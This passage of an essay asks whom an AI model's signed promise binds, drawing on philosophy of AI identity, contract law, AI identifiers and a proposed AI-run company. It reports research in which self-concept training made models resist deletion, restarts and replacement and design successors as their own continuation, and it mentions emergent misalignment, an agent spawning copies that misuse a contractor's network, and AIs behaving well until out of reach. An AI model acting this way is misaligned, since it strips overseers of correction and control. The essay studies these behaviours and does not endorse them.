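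Another reply is that a promise need not depend on the character of whoever holds the key. Leskelä discusses simple automatic mechanisms, such as investments a company cannot reverse. A program that erases files or a deposit the developer forfeits works in the same way. These mechanisms survive any retraining, but they handle unexpected events badly and cannot be used for most of the agreements people would want, such as a promise to be discreet with suppliers.

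Reputation might also help, since a successor that wants clients has a reason to keep old promises. Leskelä objects that an agent planning for the long term would behave honestly while little was at stake, whatever it meant to do later. Leskelä also considers an arbitrator, a much more capable system that several agents build together to judge whether each of them is sincere. It would be expensive and would probably have to rely partly on an agent's origins and history, so proofs of training would be useful evidence.

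Leskelä writes about systems that change themselves, whereas in the firm's case the developer changes the model. The developer could therefore strengthen the model's promise by giving up, until 2029, the power to retrain it, but would then have to leave the translation leak unrepaired or take the model out of service.

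## Which entity the signature binds

A statement of succession names the weights that take over a promise, which assumes that the promise belonged to a set of weights. The engineering firm knows only that the signature on the confidentiality promise it received matches a verification key. The party behind the key could be the weights, the instance that wrote the promise, a character the weights can produce, the lineage of related models, the developer, or a company set up for the purpose.

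These candidates differ in what would happen to the promise if the developer started a second copy, fine-tuned the model, or ended the process that wrote the promise. All three events are ordinary, and the table shows the result of each.

| Party behind the key | A second copy starts | The developer fine-tunes the model | The process ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Both copies owe confidentiality | The party is gone | The party survives as a stored file |
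| One instance | The copy owes nothing | The party probably ends, since the new weights need a new process | The party is gone |
| A character or set of preferences | Both owe it while they share the character | The party survives if the character does | The party survives wherever another system has the character |
| The model lineage | Both owe it | The new version owes it too | The party survives while any member does |
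| The developer | The developer owes it for both | No change | No change |
| A company set up for the model | The company owes it, and a copy acts for the company only if it has the key | No change | No change until the company dissolves |

The firm needs a party that covers the second copy, survives a repair and still exists at the end of 2028. An instance fails on all three counts, because the developer could load the designs into a new conversation that owes the firm nothing. If the party is the weights, the promise binds every copy, even one without the signing key, but changing a single weight would end that party. A lineage survives almost anything, but it has no money and nobody can sue it. If the model is open, its lineage also includes other companies' versions, whose owners may never have heard of the promise.

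### One conversation, one character or one chain of memories

Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding what a chatbot user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes this entity as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, terms that leave open whether it has a real mind. He identifies it with the memory thread of a single conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey the debate in *Where is the Mind?* and give Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison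 with an online shopping cart, which runs on computers around the world although the customer sees one cart.

On this view, the firm's counterparty is the conversation in which the model made the promise. A conversation with the firm's competitor is a different party, even if both use the same weights and signing key.

Chalmers's thread also survives a change of model, such as when a company passes a conversation from its standard model to a slower reasoning model. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over at that point. While a language model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to pick the next one. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to these stored results after 100 tokens, and some of what the links carry resembles an intention.

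Their example comes from an experiment in which a Claude model had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the line, its activations already represented the word "rabbit", and it wrote towards that word. If a new server running the same weights took over partway through the line, it would rebuild almost the same intermediate results from the transcript. A different model that took over after the words "His hunger" would have the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Similarly, a replacement model could read the promise to the firm but might have nothing corresponding to the plan or inclination behind it.

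Jonathan Birch, another philosopher in the survey, rejects all of these candidates. He thinks a transcript and a shared set of weights connect one step of a conversation to the next too weakly for anything to persist, and that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. If he is right, the signature can bind only a person or a company.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the party is a persona, meaning a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits. Developers train their models to behave as a helpful assistant by default, but fine-tuning on a narrow task can bring out a different persona. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for instance, also gave violent and deceptive advice on unrelated subjects.

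Such changes may be measurable. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their average activations in each. A few directions accounted for most of the differences between roles. In Gemma 2 27B, whose activations have more than 4,000 dimensions, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation. An auditor with the weights could perhaps use such measurements to check whether a repaired model still has the character the firm tested.

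A persona would still be a risky party to contract with. Users can push a model into another character mid-conversation, so the developer could disown any inconvenient signature by attributing it to a different persona.

Much of this debate builds on *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He argued that what matters in survival is the chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits connecting a person's earlier and later selves. He imagined surgeons dividing a brain and putting each half in a new body, so that two people wake up with the same memories. Two people cannot both be the original person, but Parfit concluded that the original has lost nothing that matters in survival. Forking can easily do the same to an AI agent. His argument does not settle whether each fork owes the firm confidentiality, because he was asking what a person has reason to care about, not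 what people owe each other.

Parfit's remarks on commitments are closer to the firm's problem. He suggested that a person's responsibility for an old promise may weaken as the connections to their earlier self weaken. He also described a young Russian who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants, but fears that he will lose his ideals. The young man signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. A trustee would have the wife's role if the developer needed the trustee's signature to release the model from its promise.

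### Training a model's idea of "I"

A model's idea of what it is may influence which promises it treats as its own. Shanahan (2025) suggests in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether training can determine what "I" refers to and, if so, what effects that has.

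One study trained five versions of each of five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, for 25 versions in total. Each version of a model was taught a different idea of what it is: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. The training data for each version was 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was, what else would count as it, which changes it would survive, and when it would end. Another model checked that no answer expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

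Hao and Ho then asked the versions to make choices in hypothetical scenarios. In one set, an operator proposed to end one feature of the deployment, with no effect on performance. Versions that identified with their weights refused to have them deleted 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models. Versions that identified with the running instance refused a restart 52 points more often. Versions that identified with their goal refused a new one only 8 points more often. Most versions did not become more likely to refuse changes in general, and in 14 of 20 comparisons they refused other changes less often.

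Three further situations concerned other deployments:

- The model learned of an identical deployment, with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, and had to say whether it was "you, or a different individual".
- An operator proposed to shut the model down and hand its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated one.
- The model was building a more capable successor. It could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that put the model's instructions first, or as a separate individual that took instructions from the operator.

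| Idea of "I" | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one | Makes the successor its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 43% |

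The untrained models slightly preferred an unrelated replacement. After training, four of the five groups strongly preferred an identical one, while the instance versions rejected both. The family versions' 39% probably understates the effect, because many answered that the two deployments were parts of one self, which Hao and Ho counted as a "no".

When the versions could also change the mix of examples in a successor's training data, 67% to 88% of their answers raised the share that taught their own idea of "I". In a further test that separated this idea from the thing it refers to, the family, goal and preference versions gave the successor their own lineage, goal or preferences at least 94% of the time, and hardly ever taught it the idea alone.

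Hao and Ho's scenario contains no instruction about how to configure the successor and leaves that decision to the model. They nevertheless describe a model's choice to make its successor a continuation of itself as going against the operator's instruction. The result shows what the versions prefer when they are free to choose, which is less alarming than disobedience.

The five models also differed somewhat from one another. On average, approval for making an unneeded copy of the current deployment rose from 15% in the untrained models to between 42% and 53% in every group except the instance versions. But Gemma's approval fell from 69% in the untrained model to at most 12% in its trained versions. Untrained gpt-oss refused to decide in 28 of 32 cases, which Hao and Ho counted as disapproval.

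If these results carry over to promises, a developer can shape a model's view of whom its promise binds with little training, since each version needed only 150 training steps. Suppose the model makes its promise to the firm while it identifies with its weights. The developer could then retrain it to identify with a single running instance and give a new instance the designs. When asked about the promise, the new instance might answer that a different individual had made it.

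A developer could also use this training to benefit the firm, since a model that identified with its family might regard its predecessor's promise as its own after a repair. The family versions were also less likely than the untrained models to refuse new weights, a new goal or new preferences, which suits a developer that has to fix a leak. But 48% of the time they made the successor their own continuation, and 8% of the time they put their own instructions above the operator's. A developer that wants to stay in charge of its models might reasonably decide that a more durable promise doesn't justify these behaviors.

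Hao and Ho tested only choices among fixed options. They did not ask about promises, and the models had no tools and could not act on their choices. The answers about identical deployments follow almost directly from the training, since a model that has learned that anything with its weights is itself only has to apply that definition. The changed attitudes to replacement and to successors are more informative, but Hao and Ho trained each version only once, on a small set of similar texts, and did not test whether later training would erase the effect.

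### Whom the law binds now

Under current law, a court looks for a person or company behind a model's promise, so it does not need to know what the model means by "I". eIDAS reserves signatures for natural persons, so the developer's server can only apply a company seal to the promise. The seal is evidence that the text came from the developer and is unaltered. National contract law determines whether the text is a binding promise.

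American law deals with contracts made by software more directly. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract between the parties that use them, even if no human reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person to be bound. The developer therefore couldn't escape the promise merely because no employee had read it. The firm might still struggle to attribute the promise to the developer if the terms of service say that the model's answers do not commit the developer to anything.

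A Canadian case from 2024 suggests that blaming the software is unlikely to work. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The customer won because he had been misled, rather than because the chatbot had signed a contract, but the same argument would probably also fail for the developer in the firm's case.

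Under all these rules, the responsible party exists before the model makes its promise and remains after someone starts a copy, retrains the model or ends a process, but the firm has to be able to find that party.

### Tracing an act to a person, or to an AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe the problem of thin identity, which is how to connect everything an AI does to a human who can answer for it. They imagine a person in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the route.

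To address this kind of problem, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each instance, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Those who deal with the instance could then get information about it, such as safety certifications or whom to contact if the system malfunctions. A second copy would have a different identifier, and an investigator could still look up the first copy after its process had ended. The firm could learn which instance had made the promise and who was running it.

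Arbel and colleagues count this among the proposals that could solve thin identity but not thick identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals. They think the law needs thick identity because people cannot supervise everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would not be enough to hold Walmart liable and leave the employee alone. Similarly, they want the law to be able to punish and reward AI agents themselves.

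A penalty deters only if it reaches the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are twins. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Instances of a model could resemble either pair of twins, depending on their goals, which are hard to observe.

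### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that AI systems run and people own. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry would list its owners and verification keys. When the owner sets up the company, an AI manager receives the master signing key, which it can use to give other AIs limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. The registry could also publish these limits so that a counterparty could check them before agreeing.

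Every action taken with a valid credential would count as an action of the A-corp. The company could not escape a contract by arguing that a subordinate AI had exceeded its authority, as an ordinary company sometimes can. The owners would normally lose no more than their stake, although courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding of the company.

Arbel and colleagues expect control of the money to sort AIs into thick agents without anyone inspecting their goals. An AI needs resources to achieve any goal, above all computing time. Suppose one instance holds the master key and wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first shares the key, the second can spend the money on its own plan, and the first has no legal remedy because the law recognises only the A-corp.

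The Istanbul instance therefore has a reason to give full control only to AIs that it is confident have the same goals. It might let the Copenhagen instance look up the price of a car to the airport, and extend its powers as trust grows. If a manager misjudges a colleague, the two may race to spend the A-corp's money until it can no longer pay for computing time and fails. In the long run, the companies that survive should be those whose managers have the same goals.

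The mechanism would take time, and other people could lose money while badly organised A-corps failed. Arbel and colleagues answer three broader objections:

- Critics may say that penalties work on people through fear and pain, which AIs may not feel. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI only has to behave as if it pursued goals, since losing resources makes any goal harder to reach.
- An AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop, and an A-corp would help it get there. They reply that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would want to defend the system they profit from. This is weaker against an AI that expects its final move to put it beyond the reach of courts.
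- A-corps might come to control much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax them and bar them from critical sectors, which assumes that governments would still have the power to do so.

Other legal scholars want to keep responsibility with people. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mainly for crime. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think existing technical and commercial controls constrain agents substantially, and that the people and firms that deploy agents should remain responsible. Maarten Herbosch thinks the case for treating agents as legal persons is weaker because they constantly need to consult humans. Arbel and colleagues call that point dated, citing measurements by the evaluation group METR in which the length of tasks agents can complete doubled about every seven months.

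US law has gone some way towards recognising such companies. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by an algorithm, though Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. Arbel and colleagues would use an ordinary state registry instead of the blockchains that algorithmic organisations usually run on. They would eventually require any AI that takes public actions to work through an A-corp.

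The A-corp sorting mechanism depends on the AI manager actually controlling the master key. If the developer can read that key, or rerun the manager until it signs, the account will reflect the developer's goals instead of the AI's. There would still be a registered company to sue, so an A-corp could provide thin identity even if thick identity never emerged.

An A-corp would protect the firm less well against a copy without a credential. If the developer privately loaded the designs into such a copy and asked for a summary, the A-corp would not legally have acted, and a rule about public actions might not apply. The A-corp's funds also limit what the firm could recover. If a leak cost the firm $5 million and the A-corp owned $50,000, the firm would recover 1% of its loss unless a court made the owners pay the rest. The firm should therefore ask the developer to sign the promise as well,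 in its own name and on behalf of every copy and successor it runs.
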